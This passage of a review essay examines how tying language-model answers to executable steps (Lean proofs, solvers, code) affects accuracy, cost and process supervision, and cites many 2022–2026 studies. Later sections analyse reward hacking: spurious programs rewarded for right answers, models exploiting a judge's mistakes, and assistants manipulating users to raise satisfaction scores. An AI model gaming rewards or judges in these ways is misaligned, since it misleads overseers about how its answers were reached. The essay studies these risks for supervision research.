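A Lean proof may not match the English argument it is meant to translate, and one proposed explanation is how models produce these translations. A model starts with a theorem in Lean and an argument in English, and revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the theorem, but not whether it follows the English argument. A model that encounters a mistake in the argument therefore has a reason to find a different proof.

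To demonstrate this, they wrote a wrong proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean code that compiles, the model found the right factorization and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw the two side by side might think Lean had confirmed the wrong proof. The sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts could have survived formalization in the same way.

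One of their examples from the Navier–Stokes solution concerns Lemma 8.6. It takes a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and finds another function, φ, whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The lemma limits the size of φ and its derivatives. If ‖G‖ₘ stands for the largest absolute value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m takes, the two versions are:

Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

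Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C′ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it needs a bound on one more derivative of F. The paper's version still looks right. F is a sum of waves with frequencies k, and if its derivatives up to order m + 4 are bounded, the size of each wave is at most proportional to |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m. That leaves |k|^−3, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the extra derivative to get |k|^−4 and sums that instead. Since F is smooth, the extra derivative always exists, and the weaker bound was enough for the Lean proof, but the kernel never checked the bound printed in the paper.

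The second example is an inequality used as a step in proving that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and its bound is derived differently, so neither version can simply replace the other.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This explains the mismatch but doesn't dispute it. OpenAI could also point out that its Lean files are described as formalizations of the paper's "results", which need not include its arguments. That defence works for the main theorem but less well for Lemma 8.6, which is also a result in the paper. Anders Hansen, one of the critics, thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The two sides therefore seem to agree about the theorem, but whether anyone should trust the paper's intermediate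 steps remains open.

Those steps matter because mathematicians want methods they can use elsewhere. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Anyone who uses Lemma 8.6 from the paper in their own work can rely on the Lean proof only for the weaker version.

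Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general argument. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if n exists, but no such n exists for the equation x + y = n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A Lean translation can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore gives r the value 1, although the textbook's r is undefined.

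No program can determine, for every equation of this kind, whether such an n exists. This would be true even of a program that could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no translator can recognize every passage it ought to refuse.

The argument rules out a perfect translator but gives little indication of how often a good one would fail. A translator could write "if such an n exists" into the theorem, or decline to translate the passage. People can't settle every such case either, and they still write reliable mathematics. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes solution have a simpler cause, which is that nothing in the process required the two proofs to agree.

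Requiring a paper's proof to agree with the Lean proof would mean comparing every definition, lemma and argument in the paper with the Lean code. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid this work, because someone would still have to compare the two English arguments. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in late October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

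### Questions without an agreed statement

In these mathematical cases, experts can at least compare a formal statement with a fairly precise original. Even in mathematics, this is sometimes difficult. For example, formalizing the claim that Yang–Mills theory "exists" requires first specifying which properties a theory must have to exist.

Most questions outside mathematics have no agreed formal statement. Lean could verify that a refund for the coat follows from a formal version of the shop's rules, but somebody would first have to write the exception for sale items into those rules. In the dispute about immigration and the welfare state, a proof could show that a calculation gives a particular number, but researchers would still disagree about whether that calculation answers the question.

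## What binding answers to steps costs in accuracy and effort

If a program crashes or a solver can't read a formula, the steps give no answer. The system then has to decline, guess or fall back on another method, usually a chain of thought. Write r for the share of questions on which the steps run, A_run for the accuracy on those questions and A_fallback for the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is

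A = r · A_run + (1 − r) · A_fallback

Suppose the steps run for 90% of the questions and give the right answer to 85% of those, while the fallback gets 70% of the others right:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.835

The system is right 83.5% of the time, but a tenth of its answers come from a fallback instead of executed steps, so they aren't guaranteed to follow from the steps it states. If it guessed among three options in those cases, its accuracy would be 79.8%. If it declined to answer, its accuracy would be 76.5%, but every answer it gave would follow from its steps. Systems with identical translations can therefore score up to seven points apart, depending on how they handle these cases.

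When the fallback is a chain of thought, one can compare the system with using a chain of thought for everything. The two methods do equally well on questions whose steps don't run, so the difference between them is

r · (A_run − C_run)

where C_run is the chain of thought's accuracy on the questions whose steps did run. Failed runs then cost the guarantee and some effort, but no accuracy. The system loses accuracy only if its executed steps are wrong more often than a chain of thought would have been on the same questions.

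### Large searches and unwritten facts

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares chains of thought with code written for a solver. The table gives its results for GPT-4o. GSM-Reversed gives the answer to a school math problem and hides one of the problem's numbers. ZebraLogic has puzzles about a row of houses, with clues such as that Peter is directly left of the person who eats spaghetti. The code is in Python, except for the science questions in EntailmentBank, which use Prolog.

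| Problems | Chain of thought | Code, no example in the prompt | Code, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% | – |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| GSM-HARD | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 38.1% | 71.7% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | – |

Code helped with large numbers, though GSM-HARD may favor code slightly because most of the official answers came from programs. It helped far more with the house puzzles, which need a long search. With H houses and F features, such as names and drinks, each feature can go in H! orders, so there are (H!)^F arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six features. (He and Wang give H! × F, apparently a slip, since that would be only 4,320.) A solver tries a value, backtracks when it leads to a contradiction, and tries another. He and Wang observed that the language model instead tended to deduce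 one fact after another, and it often went wrong on the larger puzzles.

The example in the prompt showed GPT-4o how to turn each clue into one constraint. Without it, the model tended to write a procedure for solving the puzzle and skip steps.

Even with a solver, accuracy fell from 75% on puzzles with four houses and four features to 12.5% on those with six of each. Larger puzzles have more clues, and one bad translation can spoil the whole specification. If a model translates each clue correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it translates all the clues in a 20-clue puzzle correctly only 67% of the time.

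EntailmentBank needs little search but a lot of background knowledge. He and Wang consider some statements hard to formalize, such as "when plants absorb carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the amount in the atmosphere falls." A reader can use that sentence as it is, but the model has to turn the condition, the cause and the change in quantity into rules before Prolog can use it. He and Wang also list statements about what is possible or necessary, and unwritten rules that people take for granted, as hard to formalize.

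Vague terms cause similar trouble. If the shop refunded only coats "in good condition", a program would need a definition of good condition or a model to judge each coat, and the solver could not check whether the definition or the judgment was right. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a plan for testing solvers with small models, limits its claims to problems whose relevant constraints can be stated explicitly.

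When code helps, most of the benefit seems to come from running it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of writing and executing code on 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Executed code beat reasoning in prose by 31.6 percentage points, but the advantage was only 0.15 points when the model wrote code and simulated running it instead.

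### Whether reasoning models have closed the gap

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models have had much more training in step-by-step reasoning. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison on logic problems with four models from 2025. Each model got one attempt, either to reason its way to an answer or to write a specification for a solver. If the specification didn't run, the system guessed at random.

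| Model | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, chain of thought | LogicalDeduction, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.6% |

On PrOntoQA, the third dataset, every model scored 100% with both methods. Averaged over all models and datasets, the solver's advantage was about 0.15 percentage points. With GPT-4, Logic-LM had gained about 12 points on each of the two datasets in the table, and LINC had gained 26 on ProofWriter.

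Those earlier systems also used other techniques, such as repairs in Logic-LM and voting in LINC, which explain part of the difference. But most of the gap closed because chains of thought improved so much that a solver could barely improve on them. These datasets can no longer show whether one method is better.

Wang and colleagues therefore generated harder problems, for which they varied the number of inferences needed:

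| Inferences needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The solver's lead grows from less than one point to 14 points. In a sample of 169 wrong chains of thought by GPT-5, about three quarters of the errors were in the reasoning, and fewer than a fifth involved made-up facts.

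The solver method also got worse on longer problems, because the model had more to translate. On the longest problems, it got 98% of the "Uncertain" cases right but only 58% of the "True" cases and 56% of the "False" ones. One would expect this pattern if the translations lost information, as LINC's did.

The solver's 14-point lead is probably larger than it would be on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues built each problem in logic before translating it into English, which makes the English easier to translate back into logic, so they treat the lead as an upper limit.

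A solver doesn't help every recent model on every task. In the tax experiment, GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it wrote a program for the law and the facts than when it calculated directly. Other ways of separating the stages also lowered accuracy. Factored decomposition scored 4.2 points lower than a chain of thought, and GPT-5 scored about 15 points lower on FOLIO when it had to finish its translation before it started a proof.

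There appear to be no similar comparisons for the strongest models released since GPT-5. Amonkar and colleagues tested newer open models but didn't ask them to answer without a program. The models' private working often contained a complete answer, though, which gives some indication of how accurate they would be without one. Of the answers the researchers could check, 2% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were wrong, compared with 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. A solver could have corrected few of DeepSeek's answers, but these figures leave out problems where the working contained no complete answer.

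Large searches still seem to be hard for language models. Sun and Meel (2026) report in *SAT-RL* that models struggle as constraints interact and the number of possibilities grows. Training models to call a solver several times while working on a problem improved results on logic tasks, including types absent from the training data.

### Models that can't write the solver's language

Weaker models have more to gain from a solver because their own reasoning is worse, but they also write more specifications that don't run. The framework by Xu and colleagues, in which the model chooses among four solvers, shows how much this can matter. These are the results on its mixture of five datasets:

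| Model | Answering directly | With solvers | With solvers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9% | 12.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 56.0% | 26.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 92.1% | – |

The same design raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 points and lowered Llama's by almost 41. Fine-tuning the small models on GPT-4o's formalizations recovered most of the loss. But Qwen-2.5-7B scored 60.8% with an ordinary chain of thought, higher than any of its scores with solvers.

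Factors other than model size also matter. In tests by He and Wang, CodeLlama-13B, an older model specialized in Python, improved its GSM8K accuracy from 22.1% to 38.9% when it wrote Python instead of a chain of thought. On ZebraLogic, it scored 35.2% with a solver, more than GPT-4o's 28.2% without one.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-nano lost 24 points on LogicalDeduction, 41 on PrOntoQA and 54 on ProofWriter when it had to write specifications. Yet it did better on competition problems with SymCode+ than by reasoning in prose. SymCode+'s retries must help, but Python is also far more common in training data than a special notation for logic. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) cites a controlled comparison of Z3, Pyke and Prover9 in which the share of translations that ran varied greatly between solvers and was closely tied to accuracy.

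### The tool-use tax

Calling a tool can itself make a model less accurate. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the tool-use tax. They measured it on GSM8K problems to which they had added distracting text, such as facts about similar people. The model could call a calculator any number of times and then wrote the answer itself.

To find where accuracy was lost, the researchers added one part of the tool-calling process at a time. They started with a chain of thought, then switched to the tool-use prompt format without a tool. Next, they let the model call a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and finally they gave it a working calculator.

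| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-use format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy tool | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini lost 4 points from the format and another 38 from the exchange of calls and replies, but gained back 28 from real results, for a net loss of 14 points. The net loss was 16 points for Qwen3-32B and 33 for Qwen3-4B.

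The split between the second and third parts depends on the dummy tool. Its useless replies may confuse a model in a way that a working tool never would. If so, the experiment overstates both the loss from making calls and the gain from real results, but the net loss is unaffected.

The distracting text that Zhang and colleagues emphasize doesn't seem to be the cause of the drop in accuracy. On the original GSM8K questions, the calculator lowered accuracy by 18 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 points for Qwen3-4B, more than it did on the questions with distracting text.

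A calculator adds little to models that already do school arithmetic well. In about 90% to 95% of the cases where a real calculator result turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model had also solved the problem with a chain of thought. The most common failure was stopping before the calculation was complete. Even with a tool that returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2%, so it must sometimes have failed to use the answer it was given.

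The loss was much smaller on HotpotQA, at 0.6 to 2.5 points, where the tools mostly searched and read the supplied text. More capable models may not have this loss at all. In the experiment by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, a code interpreter raised the average accuracy of seven commercial models on competition math. The loss also shouldn't occur in the same way with PAL, whose model has no replies to read and no further calls to plan.

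### Tokens, time and human review

A chain of thought also takes extra computation. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than models that answer without extended thinking. Using a solver should save many of these tokens, since the model only has to translate the problem.

In practice, reasoning models spend part of their private working on solving the problem themselves. Amonkar and colleagues measured how much:

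| Model | Tokens of private working per problem | Tokens spent solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26,572 | 6,123 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15,310 | 3,788 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,892 | 575 |

Models spent more tokens on solving when problems were harder. On tasks of planning a day of meetings, the tokens spent on solving rose from 3,873 for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third. More solving did not make the programs noticeably more accurate. However, 25% of programs crashed when the model had done no solving beforehand, compared with 12% when it had, so some of the solving may help the model write code that runs.

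Without any of the solving, DeepSeek would still use about 20,000 tokens of working per problem, presumably on tasks such as interpreting the problem and designing the program.

Failed runs add effort because each repair takes another model call. He and Wang found that when GPT-4o wrote Prolog for GSM-HARD without an example, its accuracy rose from 49% with one attempt to 63% with two and 71% with ten. After ten attempts, 80 of the 1,319 problems still had no program that ran. With Python, ten attempts raised accuracy by only one point over a single attempt. Retries made no difference to GPT-4o's Prolog on ZebraLogic, where the remaining errors must have been ones that the interpreter couldn't detect or the model couldn't fix.

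The number of tokens a model writes is a poor guide to how long it takes when tools are involved. While a tool runs, the server may discard its stored work on the conversation so far and have to process all the text again. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a measure that includes this. Simplified slightly, the cost of a run is

Σ_i (L_i + γ · L_i · d_i)

where L_i is the length of the text that the model has to read at turn i, d_i is the number of tokens it then writes, and γ depends on the model and the hardware. The unit is the cost of reading one token.

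With γ = 0.002, the value reported for Qwen3-32B, reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing 500 tokens takes 1,000 + 0.002 × 1,000 × 500 = 2,000 units of effort. If the model instead writes 250 tokens, calls a tool that returns 750, and then writes the other 250, the first turn takes 1,500 units. The second turn starts from 2,000 tokens of text and takes 3,000, for a total of 4,500 units for the same 500 written tokens. A system that returned the tool's output directly would skip the second turn, so binding the answer to that output can also save time.

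In a test under heavy load, this measure correlated at 0.93 with actual running time, while the number of tokens written correlated at −0.38. The second figure is less certain than it looks, because Su and colleagues' p-value for it fits about 11 data points, not the 100 they report. They also found that models often worked out an answer first and called a tool only to confirm it. Runs that used more computation tended to be less accurate, probably in part because hard problems lead to both more calls and more mistakes.

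Human review may take more effort than any of this. A ProofWriter problem contains about 18 facts and rules on average. If a reviewer took half a minute to compare each one with its formula, a single question would take nine minutes. GPT-5 already answers 98.6% of these questions correctly with a chain of thought, so few people would spend that time unless they needed to know why a particular answer was right.

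### Solvers built once and reused

Having a model build a solver once and reuse it for many problems can reduce both the extra effort and the loss of accuracy. *REACOMP* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on puzzles about rewriting text. Each puzzle consists of pairs of strings, and solving it means finding a series of replacements that turns the first string of every pair into the second. For example, replacing "a" with "o" and then "on" with "en" turns "man" into "men".

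The researchers gave coding agents about 100 records of a language model's attempts at such puzzles, both successful and unsuccessful. The agents turned the useful strategies into ordinary Python programs that search for replacements without calling a model. These are the results on 1,216 hard puzzles, some of which need as many as 20 replacements:

| Method | Solved | Tokens used on the puzzles | Cost |
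|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 32 attempts per puzzle | 68.4% | 332 million | $57.83 |
| Coding agent, working on each puzzle separately | 24.9% | 1,047 million | about $224 |
| One reusable solver | 74.7% | 0 | $0.85 |
| Seven reusable solvers | 84.7% | 0 | $7.11 |
| Seven reusable solvers, then the language model | 85.8% | 72 million | $19.89 |

Building the solvers adds to the cost. The language model alone cost just under 5 cents per puzzle, so the single solver paid for itself after 18 puzzles. On an easier set, the seven solvers scored 91.3%, slightly below the language model's 93.8%.

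In this case, falling back on the model doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a computer can check whether the replacements work on the examples, regardless of their source. But the series of replacements found by the seven solvers and by the language model were on average more complex than the ones used to create the puzzles, so some may be spurious programs that would fail on a new string.

The puzzles also suit this approach because they are written as strings that a program can read. For questions in ordinary language, a reusable solver would still need each one translated, as the handmade version of the tax law did.

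## How far these designs achieve the aims of process supervision

One reason to make a model's answer follow from its steps, despite the extra work, was that people hoped to supervise how the model reaches its answers. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this kind of supervision to the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen the results of very similar projects.

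Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to understand each part of a system's work and judge it directly. They also wanted to use AI for questions such as the effects of a policy decades from now, where nobody can check the answer in time to train on it. They worried that a system trained on results would learn to game the measure of success. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction and might steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action by itself, the assistant gains nothing by doing this, because users' later satisfaction doesn't affect the rating.

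### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions. Another was given only five worked solutions, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version generated 96 solutions per test question, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) chose among them. For each system, human raters checked the steps of 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

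| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

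Training on steps and training on answers alone produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on answers alone left more faulty steps behind the right ones. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. They found faulty steps behind 19.8% of the right answers after training on answers alone, but this figure would be 7.9% counting only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% counting errors that either saw.

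In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model that was trained on answers first found, correctly, that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

The reward model trained on answers judged steps fairly well. Its scores agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this agreement with people's labels may not hold outside math, where wrong steps may lead to the desired result more often.

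Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a set of harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but if one drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

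Choosing among many solutions to each problem, this reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labelers, and found that step labels still worked best.

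"Let's Verify Step by Step" reports that process supervision, the safer method, also performed better, and calls this a "negative alignment tax". But the experiment trained only the judge. It did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the judge, so it can't show whether that model would have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Judging the steps that produced the answer

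Both experiments used ordinary chains of thought. Uesato and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't necessarily represent what happens inside the model, "except in strictly modular approaches", and cite Selection-Inference as an example. A reviewer who approves every step in a chain of thought may therefore have approved text that the answer didn't depend on. Binding the answer to the steps meets one condition for judging a system by its steps, because a reviewer who approves a PAL program has approved the lines that Python runs to get the answer.

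Making an answer follow from its stated steps doesn't make the steps readable. A person who can't program can't judge a PAL program, and nobody is likely to read 13 million lines of Lean. Uesato and colleagues point out that process supervision generally requires more human understanding than outcome supervision. For example, one can train a system to design computer chips by measuring power use and area, but judging its individual design decisions requires an expert.

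Binding the answer to the steps also doesn't ensure that the steps are well chosen, as the coat refund showed, or that anyone has approved them. PAL, for example, runs whatever program the model writes. A developer could require a person to approve the program before it runs, but that person might not look closely, as sometimes happened with LeanSide's translations.

There is little evidence of how well these designs work on questions whose answers nobody can check, because researchers need known answers to measure accuracy. Ought gives the example of asking whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system with a bound design would search for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial with participants who resembled the person, discard the studies that failed, and summarize the rest. Ordinary software could ensure that every study went through the same checks and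 that the system recorded a reason for each study it discarded. A doctor could then check those reasons without knowing the right answer. But the software couldn't determine whether the search had missed an important study or whether the participants were similar enough.

### Two programs with the same reward

Training determines whether a bound system can profit from bad steps. Suppose it rewards only the final answer. If a* is the right answer, the average reward for a question is

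J = Σ_z P(z | q) · 1[E(z) = a*]

With a chain of thought, training can raise the reward by changing the steps the model writes or how it gets from the question and steps to an answer. When an interpreter runs the model's program to get the answer, the interpreter doesn't change during training, so training can raise the reward only by changing P(z | q), the probability that the model writes program z for question q.

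Here are two programs for the face mask problem:

```
# Program A
outings_per_day = 3
masks_per_outing = 2
days = 2
masks_per_day = outings_per_day * masks_per_outing
answer = masks_per_day * days
```

```
# Program B
outings_per_day = 3
masks_per_outing = 2
masks_per_day = outings_per_day * masks_per_outing
answer = masks_per_day * masks_per_outing
```

Both programs return 12. Program B is spurious because it multiplies by the wrong 2, so it would still return 12 if the question asked about five days.

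Suppose the model writes program A 30% of the time, program B 20% of the time, and programs with wrong answers the other half of the time. Common training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.5. A and B both earn 1, which is 0.5 above the average, so training makes both more likely.

Now suppose a program earns the reward only if its answer is right and a judge approves all its steps. A perfect judge would reject B, which would lower the average to 0.3 and leave B 0.3 below it. If the judge always approves A but overlooks B's mistake in a share m of cases, B's average advantage is

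m − (0.3 + 0.2m) = 0.8m − 0.3

This is positive if m is above 0.375, so a judge that catches the mistake in 60% of cases (m = 0.4) would still make B more likely at this stage of training. As A becomes more common, the average reward rises, and the judge has to miss the mistake more often for B to keep becoming more likely. But if the judge always misses the mistake, training never distinguishes B from A.

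Similarly, a model rewarded for its final answers could learn to put its guess into a subquestion, such as "Is it true that Tyrion uses 12 masks?" If the model that answers the subquestions is trained on the same reward, the two models could also learn to use words in ways that mean nothing to a reader. Ought's post warns that end-to-end training "messes with the meaning of the components", much as training changed what neural modules computed. Leaving the answering model untrained would remove one way for this to happen. Radhakrishnan and colleagues only prompted their model, so their experiment didn't test whether this would help.

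### Who judges the steps

Human judgment is expensive. Lightman and colleagues screened their labelers and kept checking their work. They also gave the labelers the final answers, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings but wouldn't be possible for problems nobody has solved.

A reward model takes fewer resources, but it makes systematic mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a reward model's scores can exploit these mistakes without reasoning any better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge without step labels by rewarding it for predicting whether a solution's final answer is right, which is supposed to require examining the steps. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right. It doesn't for program B, so a judge that correctly rejected the last line and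 predicted that the answer was wrong would get no reward.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with fixed checks on each step, derived from the input and output types that the step's operation declares. A step with the wrong type fails, however convincing it looks. How much the checks catch depends on how detailed the types are. Program B passes if the types only require numbers, but it fails if someone has chosen to include units, because masks per day times masks per outing doesn't give a number of masks.

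### Interpreters as the standard

When the task is to predict what a program does, an interpreter can provide the correct steps. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way. They ran each program and turned the record of its execution into questions about which line would run next or what value a variable would have. The reward was

R = 2 · [(1 − α) · R_output + α · R_steps]

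where R_output is 1 if the model predicts the program's output correctly and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of the questions about steps that it answers correctly. They set α to 0.5. A model that got the output right but only four of ten steps would earn 1.4, and one that got the output wrong but eight steps right would earn 0.8.

The table compares this with training that rewarded only predictions of outputs and inputs. Both versions first learned from worked examples.

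| Test | Without step rewards | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the program | 51.4 | 73.0 |
| Values and types of variables | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| Output of a function (CRUXEval) | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Input that gives a certain output (CRUXEval) | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| Average of all seven tests | 76.3 | 80.8 |

Most of the gain was in predicting the steps, while predictions of outputs improved by only one or two points. After further training on writing code, the version with step rewards averaged 57.1 on code-writing tests, compared with 54.9 for the version without them, so some of its earlier learning carried over.

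ExecVerify's reward adds the two parts, so a model can earn either without the other. The reward doesn't require the model to compute the output from the steps it predicts. Somov and colleagues found that large models often ignored edited code traces, and a model trained with ExecVerify might do the same.

An interpreter can also filter training data. In *Think Like You Execute*, Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a model describe in English how programs execute, then compared the variables, values and branches it mentioned with the record of the actual execution. They rejected about 30% of the samples. Training Granite-3.3-8B, an IBM model, on 25,000 of the remaining explanations raised its accuracy on a test of predicting outputs from 18.3% to 44.9%. The lower figure is the model's accuracy before any of this training, so the gain isn't due to the filter alone.

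In all this work, the program already exists and the interpreter determines what it does. An interpreter can't provide the correct steps for the face mask problem in the same way, because it can't determine which program would solve it.

### Evidence and proofs as the standard

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded individual reasoning steps in answering questions from several documents. The datasets list the evidence needed for each question, and a verifier checks whether each step relies only on that evidence. Training reinforces only the supported steps in attempts that do better than average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps in attempts that do worse. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while training on answers alone made no meaningful difference. On math problems outside the training data, the share was only 6.5 points higher.

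Gui and colleagues also changed the reward for answers. If a model starts out right on a share x of questions and wrong on a share y, a right answer earns y, a wrong one costs x, and declining to answer earns nothing. With x at 59.2% and y at 16.3%, answering a question pays only if the model has more than a 78% chance of being right. Their tests of each part, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B, show that this reward accounts for most of the drop in wrong answers:

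| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward for answers | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New reward for answers | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary reward, with step checks | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| New reward, with step checks | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Adding step checks to the new reward recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced wrong answers a little further. But the checks don't directly penalize omissions. If the listed evidence for the coat included all four facts, a model that used only the 30-day rule and the purchase date would pass every check, and only the reward for the answer would count against it. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on datasets with annotated evidence.

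Lean can check steps for which nobody has listed the evidence, but the steps must first be translated into Lean. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first mistake in proofs written in ordinary language. It evaluates proofs and doesn't train the model that wrote them. It splits a proof into small inferences, picks out the suspicious ones, and has a model translate them into Lean. The inferences are small because a prover given a larger one might prove it by a different route that avoids the mistake. For example, if a proof goes from a to b and from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid.

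Another call to a model scores how well each Lean statement matches the original claim:

S = √(S_premises · S_conclusion) · S_overall

Each part is between 0 and 1, so a statement with the wrong conclusion gets a low score even if all its premises are right. The system ignores Lean's result for statements that score too low.

With GPT-5.4, the system gave the exact location of the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, for 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. The system scored only 70.9% when translations didn't have to match the original as closely, so Lean's verdicts helped GPT-5.4 little without a strict check on the translations. The smaller model Qwen3.5-9B improved even with the looser requirements, from 53.7% by itself to 70.9%, and reached 74.0% with the full system. Lean determines whether a translated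 step is valid, but a language model still judges whether the translation matches the original.

### Whether binding has to come first

Binding a model's answer to its stated steps may be a precondition for process supervision, because rewarding the steps might otherwise improve what the model writes without improving how it gets its answers.

In early experiments on process supervision, step labels improved accuracy even though the models used ordinary chains of thought, which don't force the answer to follow from the steps. The labels probably helped because a wrong step in a math problem usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect this connection to be weaker in other domains, since manipulating users, for example, can raise their reported satisfaction. Where good steps and good results don't reliably go together, a supervisor who approves the steps needs to know that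 the answer came from them.

One objection to binding is that it moves the unsupervised reasoning to the step writer. If a model works out its answer privately before writing the program, as the models that Amonkar and colleagues tested often did, supervising only the program has no influence over that answer. This matters less when a reader can judge the finished steps without knowing where they came from, as with a Lean proof of a theorem that people stated. It matters much more for the immigration and welfare analyses, where the bias lay in the choice of analysis.

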